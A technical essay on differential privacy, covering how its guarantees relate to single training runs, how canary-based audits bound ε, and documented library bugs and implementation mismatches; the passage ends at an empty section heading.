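The ε of a training algorithm describes every model it might have returned, but Alice is affected by the one that the developer released. Statisticians have argued since the 1930s, first over confidence intervals, about whether a method's success rate over many uses gives any information about a single use.

### What 95% describes

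Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of confidence intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). Suppose a sample of people gives a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 174 cm for a country's average height. The true average is a fixed number, so it is either in that range or not. The 95% means that the method produces a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated uses. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, even experienced and highly educated people often misread the 95% as the chance that this particular range contains the true average.

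*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses a puzzle about a submarine to show how much a procedure's success rate can differ from the probability of success in a single case. Two bubbles rise from random points along a submarine 10 metres long, and rescuers want to find the hatch at its midpoint. Half the time the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch, so the stretch between them is a 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position. But if they surface 6 metres apart, that stretch must contain the hatch, because each half of the submarine is only 5 metres long. If they surface 1 metre apart, it contains the hatch only about 11% of the time. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide for rescuers who can see how far apart the bubbles are.

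Ronald Fisher objected to Neyman's theory on similar grounds, warning of "apparently contradictory inference". Egon Pearson, Neyman's collaborator, accepted that two methods could produce the same interval with different probabilities. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* quotes him as seeing no inconsistency in this, because each probability applied to the use of one method. Defenders of differential privacy can give the same answer about the exact program and the noisy program, which both print 41.2%.

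### Cox's coin flip

The best-known example of the problem comes from Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958). Cox described a random choice between two populations, one much more variable than the other, but statisticians usually retell the example with two measuring instruments.

Suppose a laboratory flips a coin to decide which of two scales to use. The old scale's errors have a standard deviation of 100 mg, and the new scale's errors have a standard deviation of 1 mg. The laboratory weighs a sample once, knows which scale it used, and wants to detect an excess weight of 100 mg. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The obvious test allows each scale a 5% false-alarm rate. A cleverer test allows the old scale a 10% rate and the new scale a rate near zero, which still averages 5%.

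| | Old scale | New scale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test: raise the alarm above | 164 mg | 1.64 mg | |
| False alarms | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Excess of 100 mg detected | 26% | 100% | 63% |
| Cleverer test: raise the alarm above | 128 mg | 5 mg | |
| False alarms | 10% | almost 0% | 5% |
| Excess of 100 mg detected | 39% | 100% | 69% |

The cleverer test is better over many repetitions. But suppose the coin chose the old scale, which then showed an excess of 140 mg. This result is significant under the cleverer test, with a stated error rate of 5%, although the test gives false alarms 10% of the time when the old scale is used. The stated rate is 5% only because the laboratory might have used a better scale.

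Cox allows that the cleverer test is appropriate if the aim is a rule with good long-run properties, though he doubts that this aim makes sense here. If the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have", he thinks the calculation should consider only the instrument that took the measurement. The result of the coin toss is known and carries no information about the sample's weight, so treating it as fixed discards no information about the weight. The statistician Erich Lehmann, a leading figure in Neyman's own tradition, also put this kind of conditioning ahead of average performance in scientific work, according to Error Statistics' *67 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut* (2025). He made an exception for some acceptance sampling, where a buyer tests many batches of goods and may care about the average.

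### Which cases to count

Cox advises judging a case by similar cases, but this leaves open which cases count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Gertrude's insurer put her risk of dying within the year at 1%, then at 2% once it counted her among coffee drinkers. Among coffee drinkers who also run marathons, the risk might be 0.5%. She belongs to all these groups. Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that if the insurer insists on people identical to her in every way, it will find none.

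Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the other interpretations of probability as well as the view that probabilities are long-run frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that treating a probability as a degree of belief does not help, because one still needs to know which facts about the individual should shape that belief.

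A released model, too, belongs to more than one reference class. One is the class of all runs of its training algorithm, which ε describes. Another is the smaller class of runs that ended with a similar error on Alice's record, in which her privacy may be better or worse. If we narrow the class to this run alone, no randomness remains, and her privacy loss is a single number. Yu and colleagues' individual ε values have this problem, because they cover only runs that followed the observed sequence of models.

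### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a clear example because the variation from one use to the next follows a known formula. It is a method for attaching a range of answers to any model's prediction, with a stated rate of success. Suppose that a model estimates house prices, and its owner wants ranges that contain the true price 90% of the time. In the common version, called split conformal prediction, the owner:

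1. sets aside 100 houses with known prices that the model did not train on (the calibration data);
2. records how far the model's estimate is from each price;
3. sorts these 100 errors and takes the 91st smallest, say $40,000;
4. reports every later estimate as a range of plus or minus $40,000.

If the new house comes from the same source as the other 100, its error is equally likely to have any rank when all 101 errors are ordered by size, so the probability that it is no larger than the 91st smallest calibration error is 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds however bad the model is, because a worse model gets wider ranges.

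The 90.1% is an average over every set of 100 houses that the owner might have drawn. Once the owner has fixed the $40,000, its true success rate (the coverage) is also fixed, and it could be higher or lower than 90.1%. If the houses are independent draws and no two errors are equal, the coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 45% of calibration sets give a coverage below 90%, and about 5.5% give one below 85%. For 30 calibration houses, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives a chance of about 15% that the coverage is below 85%, and about 4% that it is below 80%.

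The owner can ask for a stronger guarantee, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls high-probability coverage. Using the 96th smallest error as the threshold instead of the 91st makes the ranges wider, but then only about 2.4% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. This is still a claim about the method, but it limits how often an owner gets a bad threshold. The average guarantee only requires that good thresholds make up for bad ones. The δ in differential privacy has a similar role to the 2.4% here.

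The reference class problem arises again because neither promise ensures equal coverage for every kind of house. The ranges could succeed for 95% of flats but 70% of farmhouses. The owner can fix this by calibrating each type separately, but finer divisions leave fewer houses in each group. For features that vary continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that full coverage at every value is impossible without further assumptions.

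### Two positions on differential privacy

*On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (2024) calls a guarantee ex ante if privacy is assessed before the algorithm runs, in contrast to ex post guarantees.

The ex ante argument starts from the decision to contribute data:

1. Alice has to decide whether to contribute before training.
2. Nobody knows at that point which model the run will return, and nobody can choose it.
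3. Her decision can therefore change only the probabilities of the possible models.
4. Differential privacy limits that change for every outcome she might care about.

On this view, ε is the number she needs. It also limits her expected costs, because if taking part can raise the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor, it can raise her average cost only by that factor. If the study would cost her $1,000 on average without her data, through insurance, embarrassment and so on, then at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 taking part can raise that to at most about $1,105.

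The first two premises are the weakest. Nobody asked the people whose web pages ended up in VaultGemma's training data, although a developer or regulator deciding on their behalf could still use the argument. A developer can also choose the draw by running the algorithm repeatedly and keeping the model it prefers, which is a problem unless the stated ε accounts for that selection.

The ex post argument starts from the harm:

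1. Only the released model can harm Alice.
2. After the run, the model's owner can know more about her privacy loss than ε says, because the owner has the data, the noise and the weights.
3. Someone who knows which instrument took a measurement should use that knowledge.

So the owner should judge her privacy by the loss of the released model, which can be lower than the worst case. In an example from *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023), three randomized answers can each shift the odds by a factor of up to 1.5, so the worst case for all three is 3.375. The answers came out as 1, 0 and 1, so the 0 cancelled one of the 1s and the actual factor was 1.5. The paper combines the two positions by counting the actual loss for questions already answered and the worst case for those still to come.

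The extra knowledge is hard to use safely. Redberg and Wang show that merely reporting a person's exact loss can reveal the data, and acting on it can be worse. Recall the noisy count of green-eyed people, where the true count is 412 with Bob and 411 without him, and a published 414 leaves the attacker 92% sure that he is present. A developer might try to prevent such a release by drawing the noise again whenever it exceeds 2. The count then can't go above 413 without Bob, but can reach 414 with him. An attacker who knows the rule and sees any count above 413, such as 413.5, is certain that Bob is present. When he is, this happens about 14% of the time.

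The two positions are also closer for privacy than for confidence intervals. When δ = 0, the inequality holds for each output separately, so Alice's loss is at most ε whichever model the run returns. The ex ante bound is therefore also a valid ex post bound. A 95% confidence interval gives no such bound, because the 5% of intervals that miss the true value can miss it by any amount.

A positive δ allows unlucky draws, but the definition limits how often they happen. Let S be the set of models with a loss above ε + 1. Each is more than e^(ε+1) times as likely with Alice's data (D′) as without it (D), so

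Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ ≤ (1/e) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Rearranging gives a probability of at most δ/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.6δ. For VaultGemma, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, any given training sequence has a loss above 3 with probability at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over all 13 billion sequences, the average number with a loss above 3 is at most about two.

### One draw, many users

A guarantee about a procedure's average result protects people who receive many results from it. Lehmann's buyer, for example, gets some bad batches and many good ones. The users of a popular chatbot all share one result of the training algorithm, so if that model is bad, they have no good ones to offset it.

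Suppose a training recipe has a 1% chance of producing a seriously flawed model, and 100 million people will use the result. If each person had a model from a separate run, about a million would get a flawed one. If they all share one model, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a flawed model and a 1% chance that everyone does. Before training, each person's risk is 1% and the expected number of people affected is a million in both cases. But if the shared model turns out to be flawed, the recipe's low failure rate doesn't help any of its users. How much this matters depends on how much runs of the same recipe differ.

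Likewise, in the house price example, an owner whose calibration set happened to give 85% coverage, and who then makes 100 million predictions, gets about 15 million of them wrong instead of 10 million. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a much more extreme case with full conformal prediction, which uses the same data for training and calibration. With a 90% target and plenty of data, about a tenth of training sets produce ranges that never contain the right answer, and the rest produce ranges that almost always do, so coverage averaged over training sets is still about 90%. Nobody would use their scoring rule in practice, but the example shows that the average guarantee alone does not rule out such failures.

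Having many users also makes some bad draws easier to find. Roth and Tolbert argue that scale eases the reference class problem: if two models disagree about many people, comparing their predictions with outcomes will show that at least one is wrong. The house-price owner could likewise measure the threshold's coverage to within about 0.6 percentage points by checking it on 10,000 new sales. This works because coverage, unlike Alice's privacy loss, is a property of the finished predictor. No number of users could measure her privacy loss by testing the model.

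When a differentially private algorithm has an unlucky run, the people exposed are those in the training data, and the definition of differential privacy does not consider how many of them are exposed together. Compare the earlier algorithm, which publishes each person's record independently with probability one in a million, with one that publishes the whole dataset with that probability and otherwise publishes nothing. With a million people in the data, both expose one person on average, and their curves of δ against ε are identical. Alice, deciding whether to contribute her data, has no reason to prefer either. A hospital responsible for all million patients probably would have a preference, because the first algorithm exposes someone in most runs but hardly ever more than a handful, while the second almost never exposes anyone but exposes everyone when it does.

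## How audits test a privacy claim

A proof can establish the ε of an algorithm, but the developer runs a program that implements it, and a mistake in the program can make the stated ε false. A privacy audit tests that value by experiment. The auditor attacks models that the program has trained, counts how often the attack succeeds, and works out how large ε must be to allow that much success.

### A basic audit

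1. The auditor makes a canary, a training example designed to be easy to detect, such as a photograph with the wrong label.
2. They flip a coin. On heads they add the canary to the training data, and on tails they leave it out.
3. They train a model.
4. An attacker who has not seen the coin examines the model and guesses whether the canary was in. The attacker might say "in" whenever the model's error on the canary falls below some threshold.
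5. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 with fresh coins and fresh training noise. They count the hits (the attacker says "in" and the canary was in) and the false alarms (the attacker says "in" and it was not).
6. They put confidence intervals around the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.
7. They convert the two rates into a lower bound on ε.

Suppose 1,000 training runs include the canary and another 1,000 leave it out. The attacker correctly detects the canary in 600 of the first group and wrongly reports it in 200 of the second. Differential privacy requires 0.6 ≤ e^ε × 0.2 + δ. If δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 3, so ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.10.

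The measured rates could be off by chance, so the auditor can't claim that ε is at least 1.10. Most auditors use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. To be 95% confident overall, they allow a 2.5% chance of error for each rate. The true hit rate is then at least 56.9% and the true false-alarm rate at most 22.6%, so ε is at least ln(0.569/0.226), or 0.92. Allowing 5% for each rate would raise this bound to 0.95 but reduce the overall confidence to 90%.

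The attacker's "out" guesses give another bound. At least 77.4% of runs without the canary produce an "out" guess, and at most 43.1% of runs with the canary do, so ε is at least ln(0.774/0.431), or 0.59. The auditor reports the larger bound. This audit would refute a claim of ε = 0.5 but not a claim of ε = 2 or more.

### The number of runs

If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never occurring in n trials, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

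The number of training runs limits the lower bound on ε that even a perfect attack can establish. If an attack detects the canary in all 1,000 runs that include it and raises no false alarms in 1,000 runs without it, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3% and the true hit rate 99.7%, so the bound cannot exceed ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8. Splitting the 5% chance of error between the two rates lowers this to 5.6, the figure *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives for 1,000 trials. Even a program that published its whole training set would get the same bound. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 takes about 11,000 runs of each kind, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

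Auditors can get a higher lower bound on ε from the same runs if they assume more about the leak. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) treats the attacker's evidence as coming from one of two bell curves, as in the noisy count of green-eyed people. In the example, a false-alarm rate of at most 22.6% puts the attacker's threshold at least 0.75 standard deviations above the centre of the "out" curve. A hit rate of at least 56.9% puts the threshold at least 0.17 standard deviations below the centre of the "in" curve. The centres are therefore at least 0.9 standard deviations apart, and curves that far apart have an ε of about 4.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

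The same 2,000 runs support a bound of 0.92 without the bell-curve assumption and 4.0 with it. The second bound can be false if the assumption is wrong. For example, a program that printed "in" 60% of the time with the canary and 20% of the time without it would produce the same counts, but its ε is exactly ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the bell curves as a good approximation for DP-SGD. An auditor looking for bugs has less reason to rely on that approximation, because a faulty program may not leak the way a correct one would.

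### Many canaries in one run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces the many runs with many canaries. The auditor flips a separate coin for each of, say, 1,000 canaries, trains a single model on those whose coins landed heads, and gives every canary a score. The attacker guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and may abstain on the rest.

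The guesses are not independent, because every score comes from the same model and a bad training run can worsen them all. Ranking also makes the guesses dependent, since one canary's high score can push another out of the top group. The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes independent trials, so it does not apply directly. Group privacy doesn't help either, because its factor for 1,000 canaries is e^(1000ε).

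Steinke and colleagues get around this with an argument that is short when δ = 0. Suppose someone knows the model and how the coins fell for all the canaries but one. Only two neighbouring datasets remain possible, and before training they were equally likely. By the limit from the coin-flip survey, a guess about the last canary is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), however the other coins fell. The number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads in as many independent flips of a coin that lands heads with that probability. A positive δ adds a correction that grows with the number of canaries.

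At ε = 1, an attacker can be right at most 73.1% of the time, so 100 guesses should yield at most about 73 correct ones on average. If the attacker gets 90 right, the true accuracy is at least 83.6% at 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164), or 1.63.

#### Interference between canaries

The bound is valid but often far too low. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, trace the problem mainly to interference, where the effects of different examples mix in the output. For an extreme case, consider a program that prints the exact number of canaries in its data. Anyone who knows whether each of the other canaries is in the data can use this number to work out whether the last one is, so no finite ε holds. But an auditor who randomly included or excluded each of 1,000 canaries and sees "512" can do no better than guess "in" for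 every canary and be right 512 times. That is too close to chance to show any leak. An audit with one canary and many runs would easily detect it.

Adding canaries takes almost no extra work, so *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) examines whether an auditor could reach any level of confidence by adding more. Liu and Xiong report the opposite tendency in practice, with one-run audits losing more of their power as the number of canaries grows. Interference is also not the only source of slack, since the 2023 method does not reach the true ε even for simple Gaussian noise with carefully chosen settings.

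Several groups have since narrowed the gap:

- Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, replace the single pair (ε, δ) with the algorithm's full curve of possible error rates. They also account for the fact that the attacker reveals only the most confident guesses. Given the same guesses, their method produced higher bounds than earlier ones in every case they tried, and for several standard algorithms it reached the true value. It improves the conversion from guesses to ε, so it can't recover information that interference has already hidden from the attacker.
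- Liu and Xiong attack interference itself. They train the model on an artificial task of matching random pairs, built so that each canary leaves a separate trace, and judge each canary on its own instead of ranking it against the others. They report matching audits that needed thousands of runs.
- Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, drop the guesses and use the scores themselves. At every training step they measure how far the noisy gradient points in the canary's direction, and they add up these measurements over the run.

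In the last method, a single canary is nearly undetectable at Abadi and colleagues' settings of q = 0.01 and σ = 4. Over 10,000 steps, its presence shifts its normalized score by √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, in units of the clipping bound, while the noise has a standard deviation of 4. With 2,500 canaries included and 2,500 left out, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of only 0.11, so a shift of 1 is easy to detect.

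Agrawal and colleagues obtained a lower bound on ε of about 6.7 on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the claimed ε was 8, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 from two earlier one-run methods. Their calculation assumes that the other examples' gradients do not point in the canary's direction, which they checked by experiment. It also assumes that each canary's gradient always has the maximum length, which they ensured by inserting the gradients directly.

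### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

An attacker must choose a threshold, or in a one-run audit the number of guesses to make, and some choices give much higher bounds than others. Many auditors have tried several choices and reported the highest bound. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that this invalidates the stated confidence, because the highest of many noisy results is likely to be one where noise raised the bound.

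The error appeared in simulated audits that used the best possible attack and had a known true answer. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits, but when the best threshold was picked afterwards, the bound was too high in up to 19.4%. The rate rose with more data, in one setting from 1.8% with 100 samples per side to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. A regulator using such an audit could wrongly accuse an honest developer almost one time in five.

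The simplest remedy is to fix the threshold in advance. An auditor can also choose it on half the scores and calculate the bound on the other half, or divide the allowed error by the number of thresholds tried. If the 600 hits and 200 false alarms came from the best of 20 thresholds, dividing the allowed error by 20 lowers the bound from 0.92 to about 0.83. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a fourth method as a default. The auditor splits the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on each part in turn, calculates a bound on the other four parts with a fifth of the allowed error, and reports the largest of the five bounds.

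They then reran a well-known experiment by Steinke and colleagues with 5,000 canaries. The lower bound fell from 0.55 to 0.36 (34%) at a claimed ε of 1, and from 3.57 to about 3.1 (13%) at ε = 8. Across all the audits in which they replaced uncorrected selection, the reductions ranged from 5% to 93%. Part of each reduction occurs because the valid methods are cautious. Their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of the simulated audits, although 5% would have been acceptable. The true loss of evidence is therefore smaller than these percentages.

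### What the auditor can see

An auditor with what is often called white-box access sees every noisy gradient, like the attacker in the privacy proof for DP-SGD, and can also insert gradients they designed. A black-box auditor can only add training examples and examine the finished model or, in some audits, only its answers.

Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed the table's results from five earlier audits. The audits used different networks and data, so small differences between rows mean little.

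| What the auditor could see and do | Claimed ε | Bound by the original method | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| See every gradient and insert canary gradients, one run | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| See every gradient, with the bell-curve assumption | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| See only the first and last weights, but insert gradients | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| See only the finished model, but choose its starting weights | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
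| See only the finished model and plant one crafted example | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The last audit already chose its threshold validly, and a better method raised its bound. In the last two rows, the auditor sees only the finished model, but in the second-to-last they also pick starting weights that make the canary's effect as visible as possible. The guarantee for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so this is a fair test of the theorem. The result shows that a finished model alone can leak nearly as much as ε allows. The low figure in the last row reflects ordinary starting weights and a particular attack.

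Black-box audits with a single run usually give very low bounds. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen the attack in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*. Some photographs are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them, so a low error on those is weak evidence of membership. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the model's error on a given photograph, using photographs that were neither training data nor canaries. They then judged each canary by how far the model's error departed from the prediction.

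With 45,000 ordinary photographs and 5,000 canaries, half of which were in the training set, this raised the average bound from 0.208 to 0.253. Other settings gave gains of up to about threefold, but the bounds stayed around 0.5 or lower. Liu and colleagues also tried many numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, so these figures probably have the same selection bias.

Stronger membership attacks exist, but most compare the model with "shadow" models that the attacker must train. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a paper on designing canaries, uses the model's error as the score in one-run audits instead of these attacks.

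### Bugs that audits have found

Even a loose audit, whose lower bound falls well below the true ε, can catch a broken program if the program leaks enough. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the published code for backpropagation clipping, a new training method that appeared to beat the best earlier results by a factor of 30. Their lower bound exceeded the claimed ε with 99.9999999% confidence, so the claim was false. A false alarm at that confidence level would happen at most once in a billion audits.

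Tramèr and colleagues note that errors in proofs and programs are surprisingly common and can be very hard to notice. Their audit could show that the method's guarantee was false, but this type of audit does not locate the mistake.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks inside the program. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records every step that adds noise, including the noisy result. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, reusing the recorded results instead of generating new ones. Everything outside the noise steps should be identical in both runs. If it isn't, private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it. The tool also checks how much the inputs to each noise step differ between the runs, and compares that difference with the maximum stated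 in the program.

In one test of the tool, a program counts records, doubles the count and adds only enough noise for a change of 1. On datasets of three and four records, the noise step receives 6 and 8. The difference is 2, so the true ε is twice the claimed one, and the tool identifies the faulty step after two runs. If the noise step might be faulty, the tool runs that step many times on the two inputs and measures its leakage, which takes much less computation than rerunning the whole program.

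Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations, including these:

- A SmartNoise function limited extreme values in a copy of the data, then calculated its result from the original. One outlier could shift the result by any amount, while the noise stayed the same.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression set the noise for some terms from the lower end of each column's range and ignored the upper end. For a column running from 0 to 100, those terms would get no noise.
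- A formula in Synthcity set the noise to zero when one setting equalled the number of columns.
- MOSTLY AI's software ran two private calculations on the same column, each with the full budget, and counted only one. The true cost was 2ε.
- Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, set its expected batch size from the exact number of training examples. If neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, that number is itself private. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

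Cebere and colleagues generally stopped at the first bug they found in each implementation, so each may contain others. They found no violations in the parts of JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP and OpenDP that they tested. Most libraries mishandled infinite or undefined values, which can slip past the code that limits extreme inputs.

One bug overstated the privacy loss. SmartNoise's accountant for repeated queries left a logarithm out of a formula, so users would have added more noise than they needed. An audit that looks only for violations would have missed the bug, but a large gap between the measured and the stated ε revealed it.

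### Why a clean audit cannot confirm ε

An audit can refute a claimed ε, up to its stated chance of error, but it can't confirm one, because a low result may mean either that the algorithm is private or that the attack was weak. The auditor also tries only a few pairs of neighbouring datasets. If none of them includes a patient with the rare disease, the program described earlier, which prints such patients' records, will pass.

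Audits can miss rare failures even when they use the right datasets. The earlier algorithm that publishes the whole dataset with probability one in a million, and otherwise publishes nothing, has no valid δ below 10⁻⁶. If its developer claims δ = 10⁻⁹, that value is too small by a factor of a thousand. An auditor who runs the algorithm 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it publish the dataset. By the 3/n rule, the auditor would need about three million runs for a 95% chance.

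*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves a general version of this for δ = 0. The tester can run an unknown algorithm on two neighbouring datasets as often as they like but cannot read its code. They must accept algorithms that satisfy the claimed ε and reject those that miss it by a set margin, though they may sometimes be wrong. No such tester can work with a finite number of runs. An output that is possible on one dataset and impossible on the other breaks the guarantee, however unlikely it is, and for any number of runs there is an algorithm that produces such an output too rarely for it to show up.

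Gilbert and McMillan show that certifying that an algorithm is private remains impossible even if the tester knows its average output on each dataset, as long as some private algorithm has those averages. For a noisy count, the tester could know that the averages on two datasets are 411 and 412 and still be unable to certify that the noise makes the count private.

Access to the code helps auditors find bugs, but their tests still cover only the inputs and paths they try. Cebere and colleagues describe their tool as sound but incomplete, meaning that any bug it reports is a real error, but a clean result doesn't rule out bugs in untested cases. Confirming ε therefore requires a proof about the algorithm and reasons to trust that the program implements it correctly. A clean audit can add to those reasons by making bugs it would have caught, such as a missing noise step, less likely.

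### Whether a one-run audit concerns the algorithm or the model

An audit with thousands of runs tests the algorithm because it samples many of the models that the algorithm can return. A one-run audit examines a single model, but its conclusion is also about the algorithm, namely that so many correct guesses would be very unlikely if the algorithm satisfied the claimed ε.

The algorithm that publishes its dataset on heads and a blank page on tails shows that auditing one model can refute a privacy claim about the whole procedure but cannot confirm it. On heads, a one-run auditor identifies every canary and refutes any modest ε. On tails, the auditor finds nothing, and the lower bound on ε is zero. Both bounds are correct for the same algorithm.

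A weak audit result shows only that this attack recovered little about these canaries from this model. It does not measure Alice's privacy loss, because the auditor never randomized whether her record was in the data. The result may not apply to her either, since canaries are usually easier to detect than ordinary records but could be harder to detect than a very unusual one.

Liu and Xiong separate two aims that earlier audits had mixed. An auditor who wants to test the training program can train a throwaway model on artificial data chosen to make leaks easy to spot. The result applies to a released model only if the developer used the same program to train it, which needs separate proof. An auditor who wants to estimate the leakage from a particular dataset and model has to put the canaries into the real training run. The canaries may then make the released model worse, and those that do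 little harm are often harder to detect. Liu and Xiong reduce this conflict by giving the model separate training objectives for its main task and for the audit, and report only a slight loss of accuracy.

Neither approach works for a model already released without canaries. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes comparing examples known to be in the model's training data with examples known not to be. No coin flip decided which examples were used in training, so the two groups may differ in other ways. If all the training documents date from before 2025 and all the others from 2026, an attacker could tell them apart by their dates without looking at the model. The method corrects its estimate for such differences, so its lower bound depends on how well the auditor has accounted for them. An ordinary audit doesn't need this correction because coin flips decide which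 examples are included.

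## Proving that the stated training procedure was the one run

The program that trains a model can differ from the algorithm in the privacy proof even when it has no bug of the kind audits usually find. Researchers have documented two such mismatches in widely used software, one in how programs pick the examples for each training step and the other in how computers do arithmetic.

### Shuffling instead of independent sampling

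Most DP-SGD software shuffles the examples, but developers usually report the ε that the proof gives for independent sampling. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared the two for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = 10⁻⁶. At a noise scale of σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Ignoring δ, an attacker who started out 50% sure that Alice's record was in the data could become at most 88% sure under the reported ε, but the limit is above 99.99% under the ε for shuffling. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with independent sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

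Shuffling leaks more than independent sampling because every group has the same size. Suppose each group contains 100 examples, and the clipped gradient of every example except Alice's is −1 in some direction, while hers is +1. Groups without Alice then sum to −100, and her group sums to −98. If the developer had blanked out her record, her group would sum to −99. With little noise, an attacker can look for the group that stands out and check whether its sum differs from the others by 1 or by 2. Under independent sampling, knowing which groups the other examples are in reveals nothing about which group Alice's is in.

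At σ = 0.5, going through the data in a fixed, known order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection there. These are worst cases, and ordinary gradients are rarely so uniform, but the stated ε is itself a worst-case guarantee. A developer also can't correct the reported figure with a simple factor, because the comparison reverses for large enough ε, where shuffling has the smaller δ.

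Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, found that the gap persists over several passes, whether or not the program reshuffles between them. They also made independent sampling practical for large datasets. Independent sampling produces groups of varying size, but some chips need inputs of a fixed shape. Their program therefore sets a maximum size, fills smaller groups with zero-weight dummy examples and drops random examples from larger ones. If the intended size is 1,000 and the maximum is 1,200, a group exceeds the maximum less than once in a billion steps, and the revised proof accounts for this.

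With the same noise, the two kinds of sampling gave similar accuracy. With correct accounting, shuffling was less accurate at small ε. The mismatch is therefore avoidable, but *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still shuffle for efficiency.

### Noise with missing values

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that these gaps can break a differential privacy guarantee. Programs commonly make Laplace noise by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and taking its logarithm. Rounding in both steps makes some noise values too common and others impossible.

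As an exaggerated case, suppose the noise added to the count of green-eyed people were always an even number. A published 414 would then reveal that the true count is 412, with Bob, and not 411. Adding larger even numbers would not help. In Mironov's real example, the true count is 0 or 1 and ε is 1/3. One possible output just above 1.5 can only come from a count of 1, and the next number the computer can represent, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ higher, can only come from a count of 0.

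Mironov then tried counts of 100 and 101 with noise on the scale of a million, for a nominal ε of 10⁻⁶. A single answer ruled out one of the two counts almost 40% of the time. He used this to attack PINQ, a system for differentially private queries, by asking how many records began with each possible character. Each answer excluded about 40% of the wrong counts, so he repeated the question until only the right one was left, then moved on to the next character. He recovered a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, and by PINQ's accounting the total ε would have been below 10⁻⁶. All four general-purpose systems available at the time were vulnerable to the attack.

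Mironov's fix adds the noise first and then rounds the sum to a coarse grid, so that every dataset has the same possible outputs. He proved that this is private at a very slightly higher ε. The extra rounding error is smaller than the scale of the noise. Rounding the noise before adding it does not solve the problem, because two true answers can differ by less than the rounding step.

Rounding can also increase one person's influence. In another of his examples, a program adds about a billion numbers in order, the first very large and the rest tiny and negative. Raising the first by 1 makes the computer round away all the later numbers, so the total changes by 129. Noise scaled for a change of 1 would be far too small.

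Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, extended the attack to Gaussian noise and to neural networks trained with differential privacy. Talk slides posted by the computing association USENIX (2023) list OpenDP as vulnerable but since fixed. Diffprivlib had a fix only for Laplace noise, and the developers of SmartNoise Core had abandoned it without fixing it.

### Replaying a log of the training run

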